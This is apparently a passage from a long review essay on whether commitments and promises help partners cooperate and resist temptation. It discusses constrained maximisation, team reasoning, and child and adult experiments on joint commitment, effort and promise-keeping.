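Some philosophers think reason alone could hold Ada to her promise. On the usual view of rational choice, she can adopt only plans she will still want to carry out when the time comes. She foresees that she will not want to help tomorrow, so she cannot sincerely offer to. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser instead adopts the plan that does best as a whole and carries it out because she adopted it. If Ben knows Ada is resolute, he helps her, she helps him, and she gets 3 instead of 1.

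McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, reports David Gauthier's related conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than maximise one's own utility. An agent with this disposition, called a constrained maximiser, cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. She passes up some gains, but she can make up for them because others who recognise her disposition will cooperate with her.

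Ada benefits because Ben believes she is disposed to keep her commitment, and by tomorrow she will already have had that benefit. Gauthier holds that it is rational to carry out an intention that it was rational to adopt. His critics reply that he has shown only that having the disposition is beneficial, not that Ada has a reason to act on it once doing so would leave her 2 points worse off.

Even the claim that the disposition is advantageous depends on how well people recognise it. Suppose that a share q of the population are constrained maximisers and everyone else always defects. A constrained maximiser correctly recognises another with probability p, and mistakes a defector for one with probability r. Assume for simplicity that when two constrained maximisers meet, either both recognise each other or both fail to. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constrained maximisation does better than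 always defecting only if p/r is greater than (1 + 3q)/(2q). If half the population are constrained maximisers, p has to be more than 2.5 times r.

The students in the prediction studies would not meet that condition. If the odds of predicting cooperation are 2.2 times as high for cooperators as for defectors, p must be less than 2.2 times r. In this simple model, constrained maximisation could then be advantageous only if more than about 70% of the population already practised it, and even then it might not be. Franssen (1994) suggests in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population that simply follows rules. If the others are also choosing strategically, the argument does not show that everyone should rationally become a constrained maximiser.

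It is also unclear exactly what two constrained maximisers would do. Each cooperates if the other would, so neither can settle its choice before the other does. *Emotions as strategic signals* endorses Ken Binmore's criticism that games which allow constrained maximisation make no consistent mathematical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Peter Danielson approached the problem by writing computer programs that can read one another. Some pairs of these programs could loop endlessly and never make a move, but he built an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with a copy of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. This solution suits a program that cannot rewrite its own rule better than it suits Ada, who could later reconsider.

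### Team reasoning

In each solution so far, Ada asks what she should do. Michael Bacharach, and later Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, developed an alternative called team reasoning, in which each person asks "What should we do?" and then does their part. If the pair's payoff is the sum of their individual payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma gives them 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect, so the best plan for the pair is for both to cooperate. Gold and Sugden use this form of reasoning to explain what makes an intention shared.

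For Bacharach, people reason in this way when they identify with a group. They do not choose to identify, but are prompted to by features of the situation, such as common interests or needing each other's help. *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment* points out that the more competitive the game, the less likely people are to identify with each other. Team reasoning may therefore fade as temptation grows, which is when partners most need it. A person who does identify can also be exploited. If Ada is certain to defect, Ben still does better for the pair by helping, since they then get 5 points between them instead of 2, but all 5 go to Ada.

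The same paper argues that, on the team reasoning account, no one has a reason to ask for release from a joint commitment or to grant it. Suppose two people facing a prisoner's dilemma are jointly committed to cooperate, and one of them would like to stop. If she thinks as an individual, she should defect without warning so that her partner goes on cooperating. If she thinks as a member of the team, she has no reason to want to stop. Her partner should refuse to release her whichever way he thinks, and if he thinks as an individual, he should then defect.

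The paper extends this conclusion, with minor changes, to every case of joint commitment, but the conclusion does not fit Karl's concert. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3 and 0, as in the earlier stag hunt, and the concert is worth 6 points to Karl. If he and Ines carry the table, they get 8 points between them. If he leaves without warning, he gets 6 and she gets 0. If he asks first and she agrees, she can do something else with her evening for 3 points, which brings their total to 9. Team reasoning would then recommend that he ask and that she let him go. Team reasoning can explain release when an offer changes what is best for both partners together, but not when the offer only benefits one of them at the other's expense.

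### Is commitment a motive of its own?

Saying "Yes, let's" could activate these motives, although most of them can also work without any agreement. Karl may find it worse to let Ines down after telling her he would help. If he leaves, he breaks their agreement, and her friends can hold that against him. Agreeing may also lead them both to think of the table as "our" job.

Suppose Karl and Ines are in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. If Karl defects while Ines cooperates, guilt lowers his payoff by 1.5 points if they have no agreement and by 3 points if they have agreed to cooperate. Without the agreement, he does best to defect however much he trusts her, but with it, he does best to cooperate if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to do the same. The agreement changes his best choice in that case by strengthening a motive he already had.

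Alternatively, Karl may also be moved by the fact that he owes it to Ines to carry on. Hume's account leaves some room for this. He thinks people first keep their promises out of self-interest and a moral sentiment develops later. Someone brought up with that sentiment may keep a promise simply because she made it, even if nobody would ever learn that she had broken it. Her motive would have originated in self-interest, but she would not need a self-interested reason to keep this particular promise.

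The two views make different predictions when the other motives are weak or absent. Karl might be able to leave unnoticed, expect never to see Ines again, or know that she was not counting on him. If commitment works only through guilt, reputation and team spirit, having agreed should make little difference to whether he stays. If being bound motivates people by itself, having agreed should still make him more likely to stay.

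## Do partners in a joint activity resist temptation for longer?

Developmental psychologists have run the experiments that most resemble Karl's phone call. They give a child a partner and then offer the child something better to do. Psychologists who study adults have more often given people a dull task and measured how long they continue after a partner has worked to make the task possible. People persist longer under some conditions than others, but few of these experiments vary whether the partners have agreed to anything.

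### Children who already have their reward

In *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) had 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, work in pairs on an apparatus that released rewards. One child in each pair got her reward early, so she had nothing more to gain, but her partner would get nothing unless she kept working. Ada is in the same position once her corn is in the barn. The older children eagerly kept helping, and did so more readily than in a control condition without collaboration. The younger children did not show the same readiness, although a second study confirmed that they understood the task.

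The control condition shows that general helpfulness doesn't fully explain the result. Something about having worked together made the older children more willing to finish. But nobody had asked them to agree to anything, and continuing took only a little effort.

In Gräfenhain and colleagues' 2009 experiments, some children explicitly agreed to play a game with an adult, while others played alongside her without agreeing. An experimenter then tempted the child away. Three-year-olds who had agreed were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving. In a second set of experiments, published in 2013, three-year-olds who had agreed to do a puzzle together waited for a delayed partner and helped her get her reward after receiving their own.

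Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017), in *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises*, point out that the children in these comparisons who agreed to play together then did so, while the others played individually. Either the agreement or the shared activity could therefore have produced the difference. They also note that in the 2009 experiments four-year-olds took longer than three-year-olds to leave a game of either kind, so what looks like stronger commitment in older children may partly be better self-control.

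### The sense of commitment

If shared activity can keep people going without an agreement, psychologists need to explain what motivates those people. In *The Sense of Commitment*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) aim to explain what leads people to feel and act committed, what makes them sense an unspoken commitment, and how children come to understand commitment.

In *Investing in Commitment* (2018), Székely and Michael developed one part of this proposal into the hypothesis that people are more motivated to continue a joint activity when they notice that their partner has worked hard on it. The effort motivates them because it is a sign that the partner values the result and would be disappointed if the activity stopped. Such a mechanism would help people avoid wasting time on things their partners don't care about, without risking their reputations and relationships by abandoning things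 that matter to their partners.

If Ines had spent the afternoon unscrewing the table's legs and padding its corners, the hypothesis predicts that Karl would be slower to leave for the concert, even though on Gilbert's account he would be no more bound than before. The mechanism responds to evidence about what a partner wants, which may not match what anyone has undertaken to do. Whether a person feels committed can therefore differ from whether they are party to a joint commitment.

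### A game that becomes boring

To test the hypothesis, Székely and Michael built a two-player version of the computer game Snake. To collect apples together, the participant steered the snake left and right while a partner steered it up and down. Before each round, the partner had to "unlock" the game by deciphering a captcha, a string of distorted characters. Easy captchas had 3 characters and took 4 seconds to solve, while hard ones had 12 characters and took 16 seconds. Each participant played 20 rounds, half of them after a hard captcha.

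The apples came immediately for the first ten seconds, then after a delay that doubled every ten seconds. Participants chose when to stop and pressed a key to do so. In the first experiment, participants met a person in the waiting area who they believed would be their partner, but the partner was an algorithm that made occasional mistakes to seem human. In the second, the researchers told participants that their partner was an algorithm. In the third, participants solved the captchas themselves. Each experiment had 26 adults in its final sample.

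| Who solved the captcha | Persistence after a hard captcha | Persistence after an easy captcha | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner believed to be human | 85.5 seconds | 78.3 seconds | 0.023 |
| A partner known to be an algorithm | 99.1 seconds | 98.1 seconds | 0.606 |
| The participant | 82.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds | 0.588 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the captcha's difficulty had no effect. Only the first experiment produced clear evidence of an effect, and that effect was about 7 seconds, or 9%.

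Those extra seconds benefited the partner very little. On the published schedule, the wait for a new apple was already over a minute by the time a round had lasted one minute, so someone who stayed for 85 seconds instead of 78 would usually have collected no more apples. The experiment measures reluctance to stop, which is part of persistence, but it does not show that this reluctance gets more of the job done.

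Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, used a task that rewarded persistence. The 27 participants tapped a key to move a line across a screen and catch coins that appeared along the way. The line became steadily harder to move, while the coins became more valuable. Participants could leave a round whenever they liked, and they expected to split the earnings equally with a partner who had unlocked the round.

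After a hard captcha, the median participant stayed for 144 seconds, compared with 126 after an easy one, and pressed the key about 848 times instead of 759. The median number of coins to appear per round rose from 3.60 to 4.25. This makes the effect look more useful than it did in the snake game. The effect also seems not to depend on close coordination, since the partners did separate jobs. However, both experiments used small samples and excluded a substantial number of people for completing too few rounds (8 in the first snake experiment and 13 in the coin experiment).

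Stopping did not breach any obligation in either game. Deciding when to end each round was part of the snake players' task, and the coin players knew they were free to leave. Both groups were more like Patty and Fred on Fifth Avenue than like Karl on the landing. Nobody offered them anything better, either. They had to put up with boredom or tiring fingers, which might take a different kind of resistance from turning down an invitation to a concert.

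### Machine partners

Székely and Michael infer from the second snake experiment that the first experiment's result depends on people believing that a real agent is making an effort. Participants waited just as long for the algorithm to solve a hard captcha as they had for the supposed human, so waiting time alone does not seem to explain the first result.

The contrast is weaker than it looks in the table, because finding a clear effect in one sample but not in another does not show that the effects differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the difference between the human and algorithm experiments, and about 0.04 for the contrast between a partner's effort and the participant's own. With 26 people in each experiment, the data are compatible with a smaller effect for algorithms or none at all.

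Participants who knew they were playing with an algorithm stayed for nearly 100 seconds on average, longer than those who thought their partner was human. These were different groups of people whose persistence varied widely, so the difference is not evidence that people are more loyal to machines. But the experiment also gives no support to the idea that people abandon machine partners quickly. The extra persistence after a hard captcha did disappear when participants knew their partner was an algorithm.

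In 2019 Székely, Michael and several other researchers reported a different result from a robot version of the game. Participants who believed their partner was a humanoid robot persisted longer when the robot seemed to have made more effort. So the partner being artificial may not be what matters. People may see effort in a robot with a face and arms, but see an algorithm that takes 16 seconds over a captcha as merely slow. A direct test would compare algorithm, robot and human partners in one experiment, using either the same people or randomly assigned groups.

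In all these games the human decides whether to continue, and the machine's behaviour is fixed in advance. The results therefore concern how reliable people are as partners for machines. They do not show whether a machine would stay with a person when its own task became less rewarding.

### Other reasons to carry on

A sense of commitment is one explanation for the effect of a partner's effort, but several others fit much of the same evidence.

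Sunk-cost reasoning leads people to continue with something because they do not want past investment to go to waste. Székely and Michael designed their third experiment to test whether this explained participants' persistence. If it did, participants should also have persisted after solving a hard captcha themselves, but they did not.

A preprint, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, reports a different result from two preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plans in advance). In the first, people were more likely to persist after putting in effort themselves, even when stopping would waste nothing. In the second, they were more likely to persist after a partner had put in effort. People may therefore give weight to any past effort, whoever made it. The tasks differ from the snake game, so this isn't a failed replication, but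 it weakens the case for ruling out sunk costs based on one null result from 26 people.

In the second preprint experiment, participants also persisted more when they thought their partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this effect, which suggests that reputation is a separate influence.

Reciprocity is harder to separate from commitment. A participant who sees a partner struggle through 12 characters may want to give something back, and Chennells and Michael describe the sense of commitment as increasing people's willingness to reciprocate. Sympathy and liking could have the same result. If so, Karl would stay because Ines had worked hard and he felt for her, and her effort would matter only if he could see it. He would be less likely to stay for a partner who had quietly relied on him without visibly working hard.

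Effort also varied together with difficulty. Harder captchas took longer and looked more demanding, so participants may have treated the rounds those captchas unlocked as more important. Székely, McEllin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *True grit* (2026), but note that people in an earlier experiment rated the longer captchas as more effortful for the partner.

They ran their own experiment on how a partner's effort might keep people on task. They distinguish "gritted teeth" commitment, in which people notice a temptation and force themselves to resist it, from "engaged" commitment, in which people are too absorbed to notice it. If Karl were engaged, he might not hear the phone ring; otherwise he would need gritted teeth commitment to stay on task.

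To look for effortful resistance to temptation, the researchers had participants press a key whenever a digit appeared, unless it was a 3. People doing this task tend to start pressing the key for every digit, and after a mistake they slow down, apparently to concentrate. The sessions ran between 7 and 9 in the morning, when people make more mistakes. The researchers predicted that participants would slow down more after a mistake if their partner had just solved a hard captcha.

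Neither preregistered comparison supported the prediction. Participants slowed by about 16 milliseconds after a mistake in the high-effort condition and 3 milliseconds in the low-effort condition, but chance could easily produce a difference that size (p = 0.29). Their average reaction time after mistakes was slightly shorter in the high-effort condition (230 milliseconds compared with 237, p = 0.36), the reverse of what the researchers expected. After exclusions, the study had 29 participants instead of the planned 37, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

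An exploratory analysis of individual trials did find more slowing after a partner's high effort (p < 0.001), but the partner's effort accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation. The analysis used some 6,000 observations from the same 29 people. It allowed for differences in their average slowing but not in how they responded to a partner's effort, which could make the result look more certain than it is. Chennells and Michael had also found no difference in reaction times or in the steadiness of people's key presses, but their participants missed only 54 of 5,412 coins, so the task may have been too easy to reveal one. The evidence that people persist longer after a partner's effort is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they do it.

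### When only the agreement changes

None of these adult experiments varied whether the partners had agreed to carry on. To find out whether a joint commitment itself helps partners resist temptation, researchers have to keep the activity the same and vary the agreement. Several experiments with children come close to this.

Kanngiesser and colleagues had 79 children aged three and five help an adult clear shredded paper off a carpet. All the children first agreed to help. When the adult had to leave the room, she asked half of them to promise to continue and told the other half only that she would be back soon. A second adult then spent a minute drawing attention to a jingling marble track, starting with a remark and ending with an invitation to play. The researchers scored each child from 0 to 5 according to how much temptation it took before the child stopped cleaning.

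Children who had promised resisted temptation for longer than those who had not. The difference was clear among the five-year-olds (p = 0.005) and borderline among the three-year-olds (p = 0.055). Fourteen of the children who promised mentioned their commitment to the cleaning while being tempted, compared with six of the others. In a further study, a promise also kept children cleaning for longer than a reminder did, so the effect probably doesn't come only from remembering the task. But hardly any child offered to continue before the adult suggested it, and the children may have kept their promise because the adult might be cross if they broke it. These studies also don't test promises between adults with money at stake.

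In *3- and 5-year-old children's adherence to explicit and implicit joint commitments*, Kachel and Tomasello (2019) paired up 192 children aged three and five and offered one child in each pair individual rewards for abandoning a collaborative game. Some pairs had made an explicit joint commitment. Others had only an implicit one, in which both children knew that each depended on the other. A third group merely played in parallel.

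Three-year-olds resisted the bribes more often after an explicit commitment than when they played in parallel, with the implicit condition in between. Five-year-olds resisted more often in both commitment conditions than in the parallel one. By five, openly depending on each other was enough to make children more resistant, and an explicit agreement may have added little. Gilbert could say that the implicit condition already contained a joint commitment, since children can express readiness without words, while a critic could say that the children simply did not want to spoil the game for someone who needed them. We can't tell from the experiment which reading is right, because the children depended on their partners in both commitment conditions.

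Winter and Tomasello (2024), in *From what I want to do to what we decided to do*, removed most of that dependence. They showed 160 children, again aged three and five, a machine that dispensed different stickers from its blue and green sides. Each child chose a favourite side, and then one or three other children chose the opposite side on what looked like a video call but was in fact a recording. Only one marble was left to operate the machine. The experimenter suggested using it on the side the others preferred. In one condition, the others agreed and she got the child to agree too. In the other, nobody responded, and she shrugged and moved on. She then ended the call, gave the child the marble and left the room.

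The groups with and without an agreement heard the same preferences and the same suggestion, so going along with the other children or obeying the adult should have affected both. The agreement made no clear difference to the three-year-olds. The five-year-olds were much more likely to choose the others' side if they had agreed to it (p < 0.001), and it made no difference whether they had agreed with one child or three. Without an agreement, most five-year-olds followed their original preference, but they took much longer to decide. Winter and Tomasello suggest that a younger child may think "I want this but they want that", while an older one thinks "I want this but we decided that".

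The researchers had also rigged the machine to deliver the wrong stickers, so children who broke the agreement got the stickers everyone had agreed on. These children complained less than children who had chosen their own favourite without agreeing to anything. Perhaps they felt they had no right to complain, or were relieved. Either reaction would mean that the agreement still mattered to some of the children who broke it.

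Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that an agreement can keep people doing something they would not otherwise choose to do. The children were alone and did not need the others' help to get their own stickers. But they gave up little, since they were only exchanging one kind of sticker for another, and an adult had arranged the agreement. Agreeing may also have changed what some children wanted by making them curious about the other stickers.

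The experiment did not remove reputation or other people's expectations either. The experimenter had said she would take the other children their stickers in an envelope. A five-year-old may have kept the agreement because it was binding, or because she could imagine the other children opening the envelope and finding the wrong stickers.

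## Does a promise bind by itself, or through the expectations it raises?

If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing someone, anything else that raises the same expectations should work just as well. Karl might have helped Ines with furniture every Thursday for a year without agreeing to anything, and she might count on him as much as if he had promised. On this view, he would have just as strong a reason to keep helping, but hardly any reason to keep a promise that Ines did not believe. On Gilbert's account, Karl would owe Ines his help once they had agreed on it, whatever she expected.

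Economists have tested these two explanations against each other in anonymous games with small amounts of money.

### Guilt about letting someone down

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a trust game once. A truster could decline to play, which gave both players a modest sum, or leave the decision to a trustee. A trustee who defected took $14 and left the truster with nothing. A trustee who cooperated took $10, and the truster got $12 unless a six-sided die came up 1. A truster who got nothing could not tell whether the trustee had defected or the die had come up 1.

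In some sessions, trustees could first send the truster a handwritten message. Across two versions of the game, 57% of trustees cooperated when they could write, compared with 34% when they could not. Nearly all of the difference came from those who promised. Of the 48 trustees who stated an intention to cooperate, 79% cooperated, compared with 33% of the other 43, who sent a message without a promise or left the page blank.

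Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expect. The guilt of betraying a partner was fixed in the earlier examples, but here it grows with the partner's trust. Let τ be the probability that the trustee thinks the truster assigns to cooperation. Cooperation is worth $10 on average to the truster, so a defecting trustee believes that the truster is getting 10τ dollars less than expected. If γ is the trustee's sensitivity to guilt, defecting is worth 14 − 10γτ to the trustee and cooperating is worth 10. The trustee therefore cooperates when γτ is greater than 0.4. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.6 cooperates if τ is above two thirds, while someone with a sensitivity of 0.3 always defects. A promise works by raising τ, and it can become credible because the truster's belief in it gives the trustee a reason to keep it.

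Charness and Dufwenberg asked trustees to guess what trusters expected. In every version of the experiment, those who cooperated gave higher guesses than those who defected. In one version with messages, the averages were 73% and 45%. But people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others expected them to, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

Another of their results fits the theory less well. In one set of sessions, the trusters wrote the messages. Judging by the published averages, trustees in these sessions thought that trusters expected cooperation about 58% of the time, compared with 46% when nobody could write. Yet only 39% cooperated, compared with 44% without messages. Charness and Dufwenberg point instead to a regression in which trustees with the same guess about trusters' expectations were equally likely to cooperate whichever side had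 written. Higher expectations alone did not visibly increase cooperation, but with about 45 trustees in each group, neither result is decisive.

Worry about what the experimenters would think does not seem to explain the promises either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The form of the promise mattered more. When Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, let trustees send only a ready-made promise or nothing, people behaved much as they did without messages. A standard sentence may be so easy to send that neither side takes it seriously.

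### Switching partners after the promise

A promise normally creates both an obligation and an expectation. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate the two. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs before learning which of them would make the decision. Each could send two short messages, and 79% of participants promised to cooperate if chosen. The computer then picked one member of each pair as the decider, who faced the same choice as the trustee in the game above, but with euros instead of dollars.

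Before the decision, the computer gave half the deciders a new recipient from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read their new recipient's earlier conversation, which almost all of them did. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise expected just as much whether they were paired with a stranger or with the person who had made it. Deciders could work this out.

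Deciders who had made a promise cooperated with its recipient 73% of the time. They cooperated 54% of the time with a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, although they thought the two kinds of recipient expected nearly the same (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). They thought a stranger who had received no promise expected less (0.62), but still cooperated 52% of the time. Other people's promises therefore changed what deciders thought recipients expected, but had almost no effect on whether deciders cooperated.

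This is good evidence against the view that any expectation binds equally. It also fits the idea of a directed obligation, since the deciders' promises affected how they treated one particular person and nobody else. Vanberg stresses that people may still keep promises to avoid guilt, which on his reading comes from breaking an obligation.

The switch also removed personal contact, however. A decider had talked with the original partner but only read the stranger's messages, so some of the 19-point gap could come from that contact. Deciders who had chatted without promising cooperated with their own partners only 52% of the time, which suggests that contact alone did little, but these people had chosen not to promise and may have been less cooperative to begin with. It is also possible that people feel guilty only about disappointing expectations they raised themselves. Vanberg's design cannot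 test this, because someone else had raised every expectation that a switched decider faced.

### The same promise with different expectations

Ederer and Stremitzer's *Promises and expectations* (2017) kept the promise fixed and varied what its recipient could expect. In the experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a similar game. The decider could send a message, and the recipient then chose whether to stay in or opt out. Afterwards, both learned which of two random devices would determine whether the decider could share any money. The reliable device made sharing possible five times in six, and the unreliable one once in six. If sharing was possible, the decider could give up to $12, and giving cost her a third of the amount.

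Only the decider learned whether she could share. Recipients had good reason to hope for money with the reliable device and little reason with the unreliable one, though the promise was the same. Deciders who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one (p < 0.01). For deciders who had not promised, the device made no significant difference.

So expectations do affect how much people give, at least when a promise has been made, but the effect is small. Promisers thought that recipients expected $7.18 under the reliable device and $1.28 under the unreliable one. Their gifts were only 60 cents smaller under the unreliable device, or about 10 cents for each dollar of the $5.90 difference in expectations. Under that device, they gave five times what they thought recipients expected, so guilt about falling short of that amount cannot explain most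 of their generosity.

A broader version of the theory might still explain it. Recipients could have expected deciders to keep their word if they could, and the device was not meant to change that expectation. Promisers gave $2.16 more than other deciders, but the researchers did not assign promises at random, so this figure mixes the effect of promising with differences between people who promise and people who don't. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated guilt sensitivity for 104 deciders who had promised in some rounds and not in others, and just under half showed none.

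*Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) asked people about hypothetical situations, which make it easier to vary promises and expectations separately. The results support both motives, keeping one's word and meeting others' expectations, and participants cared more about disappointing expectations when a promise had created them. Their answers had no consequences for them, but the pattern agrees with the combined results of the Jena and Los Angeles experiments.

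### When only one side promises

Vanberg's pairs could make promises to each other, while Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees sent a message to which their partners could not reply. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) combined Vanberg's partner switch with Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, using 226 students in Rome. Only the trustee could write, and everyone knew the roles from the start. The table shows the share of people who cooperated after making a promise.

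| Who could promise | With the person they promised | With a stranger promised by someone else | With a stranger nobody had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players (Jena) | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Trustee only (Rome) | 74% | 70% | 59% |

In Rome, trustees treated strangers who had received a promise from someone else almost as well as partners they had made a promise to (p = 0.89). They cooperated significantly less with strangers who had received no promise. Guilt aversion predicts this pattern, which is the reverse of Vanberg's result.

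Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the Jena students had made informal agreements ("I'll promise if you promise"), and that people honour agreements for their own sake. This is close to Gilbert's distinction, although she might say that a truster who read the promise and chose to play had accepted it. Reciprocity could also explain the difference. A decider in Jena may have cooperated because she believed her partner would have done the same in her place, whereas trusters in Rome never had that choice. The researchers also mention cultural differences between the two groups of students.

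The difference between the Jena and Rome results is not certain. People favoured their own promisee over a stranger who had received someone else's promise by 19 points in Jena and 4 points in Rome. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between these gaps, but it understates the uncertainty because it treats every decision as independent, when each person made several.

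A promise can be useful evidence about a partner without making that partner any more reliable. In the Rome data, when trustees were matched with strangers who held someone else's promise, those who had made a promise themselves cooperated 70% of the time, compared with only 31% for those who had not. Neither group had promised the stranger anything, so much of the gap between people who promise and people who do not seems to reflect what sort of people they are. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters (2016) reached a similar conclusion. Trustees who wrote promises were more trustworthy even when their messages were not delivered, but average trustworthiness was no lower in a control group that could not make promises.

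### Promises outside a canteen

Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023), in *Promises on the go*, dealt with this problem by giving even dishonest people a reason to promise. They let 204 students outside a Berlin university canteen choose between €1 with no conditions and €4. Half could have the €4 only if they promised to return €2 in an envelope on their way out. The rest could take the €4 and return as much or as little as they liked. Nobody could trace an envelope to a student.

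Among students who took the €4, 63% of those who had promised returned at least €2, compared with 22% of those who had not. Slightly fewer students took the larger sum when it required a promise, so the most dishonest or the most scrupulous might have chosen the €1 instead. Among all students, including those who settled for €1, the figures are 48% and 19%. The difference is still large, and because students were randomly assigned, it does not simply reflect the kind of person who promises.

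The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the promise, because the experimenters asked only the promising group to return a specific amount. Students in that group could infer that the experimenters expected €2 back. A second experiment, with 202 students, made the request the same for everyone. To get €3 and a stamp, students had to agree to post a card back within a week. One group ticked a statement that began "I promise that I will mail back", while the other group's statement said "I will mail back". In the first group, 54% returned the card, compared with 52% in the second.

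The word "promise" added almost nothing in this experiment. But both groups had given their word, and no group simply received a card and a stamp, so the result does not show that an agreement is no better than a request. *Most people keep their word rather than their money* (Woike and Kanngiesser, 2019) covers three studies with 4,453 people, in which between 61% and 98% of promisers returned the money. People who explicitly promised were more reliable than people who had only agreed to a request, who were much more reliable than people with no commitment.

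Promising by ticking a box worked in Berlin, while ready-made promises did little in the California trust game. One possible reason is that the Berlin students could get the €4 only by making the promise, which made it somewhat like a bargain.

### When everyone in the group promises

In a group of more than two people, some members may promise to cooperate while others don't. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes studied this in 1988 using a social dilemma, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Members discussed the problem and then chose in private whether to cooperate. Cooperation was much higher in groups where every member had promised to cooperate. In the other groups, neither a person's own promise nor the number of others who had promised predicted whether that person cooperated.

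The result looks more like a joint commitment, which is not in place until everyone has expressed readiness, than a set of separate promises. If each promise had bound its speaker separately, six promises in a group of seven should have produced six fairly reliable people. But the experimenters did not decide which groups would promise unanimously. A group with one member determined to defect might fail to reach unanimity and also cooperate less for other reasons. Unanimous promises also assure each member that the others will cooperate, which is what matters in a stag hunt, so people who only want to avoid being exploited would respond in the same way.

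Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 35 years of social dilemma experiments found that communication was the strongest and most reliable predictor of cooperation. A later meta-analysis by Balliet put its average effect at about one standard deviation, with a much larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). These averages cover everything people do when they talk, from introducing themselves to working out which choice is best for the group.

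Some of the benefit arises without promises about the dilemma. In *Encouraging cooperation*, participants cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma after discussing an unrelated coordination task with real consequences, while sorting them into groups had only a fairly weak effect. In *Beyond Colors* (Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni, 2025), however, the chance to communicate did not significantly increase cooperation among Italian and foreign students, but exchanging promises did. Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa found that mutual promises also removed people's tendency to favour their own group.

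*Promises or agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of mutual and one-sided promises. Both players could send messages, and people were most inclined to keep a promise when the other player had promised in return. This supports, within a single game, the explanation suggested by the Rome experiment.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge. In California, letting only the trustee write raised cooperation by 23 percentage points, from 34% to 57%. In a separate part of Vanberg's study, which had no switching, letting both players write also raised it by 23 points, from 51% to 74%. The games and the students differed, but these results don't show that two-way promises produced a larger total gain. In both Jena and Rome, about a quarter of promisers defected on the person they had made the promise to, though in Jena they gained only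 four euros by doing so.

Mutual promises may instead differ in whom they protect. Suppose that Karl's brother had promised to help Ines with the table and Karl turned up in his place. If the Rome results applied, Karl would be nearly as reliable as if he had promised her himself, because he would know that she was counting on someone. If the Jena results applied, the brother's promise would do almost nothing to make Karl reliable, and Ines would do better to get Karl's own "Yes, let's" before they lifted the table.

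## Does commitment make a partner easier to predict?

Before Ines lifts her end of the table, she has to guess what Karl will do. A commitment makes him easier to predict only if it gives her better grounds for guessing than his habits and interests already do.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The philosophers John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie consider the proposal that people who act together make commitments so often because commitments reduce uncertainty. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, which Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, later applied to robots:

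- *Motivational uncertainty* concerns whether a partner wants the same thing and will go on wanting it. Michael and Pacherie imagine planning a walking tour of Scotland with someone who might give up after a few days and leave you alone in the middle of Rannoch Moor.
- *Instrumental uncertainty* concerns how to proceed. Two determined hikers may still not know which route to take, how far to walk each day or who is booking the rooms.
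- *Common ground uncertainty* concerns what the partners know about each other. Both may want to go in May and prefer the same route, but neither sets off because neither knows that the other agrees.

Suppose the hikers agree to start on 1 May, with one booking the rooms and the other buying the train tickets. If the agreement is credible, each can expect the other to keep walking when it rains. The agreement also settles who does what, and because they made it openly, each knows what the other intends. The hikers could get most of these last two benefits just by telling each other their plans. But a commitment can add a reason to expect a partner to continue even after they no longer want to, provided that something motivates people to keep commitments.

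Fernandez Castro and colleagues also separate two senses of "expect". A descriptive expectation is a prediction, as when you expect a friend to have a beer because she always does, and are surprised but not bothered if she doesn't. You have a normative expectation when you expect a friend to give up his seat on the subway to an older person, and blame him if he stays seated. A joint commitment entitles Ines to a normative expectation, but to predict what Karl will do she still needs evidence about whether he does what he owes.

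Partners may also have to keep renewing their common ground. Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around the Space City museum in the early 2000s, established commitments at the start of a tour but hardly dealt with them afterwards. Its designers noticed that it had to keep interacting with visitors to hold their interest. Fernandez Castro and colleagues propose that such a robot should ask the visitor to follow, check that they are following, and move back and forth a little to show that it is still guiding. They had not yet built or tested this system.

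### Could partners do without commitments?

Michael and Pacherie raise an objection to the proposal. People have many other ways to reduce uncertainty, so commitments may be superfluous.

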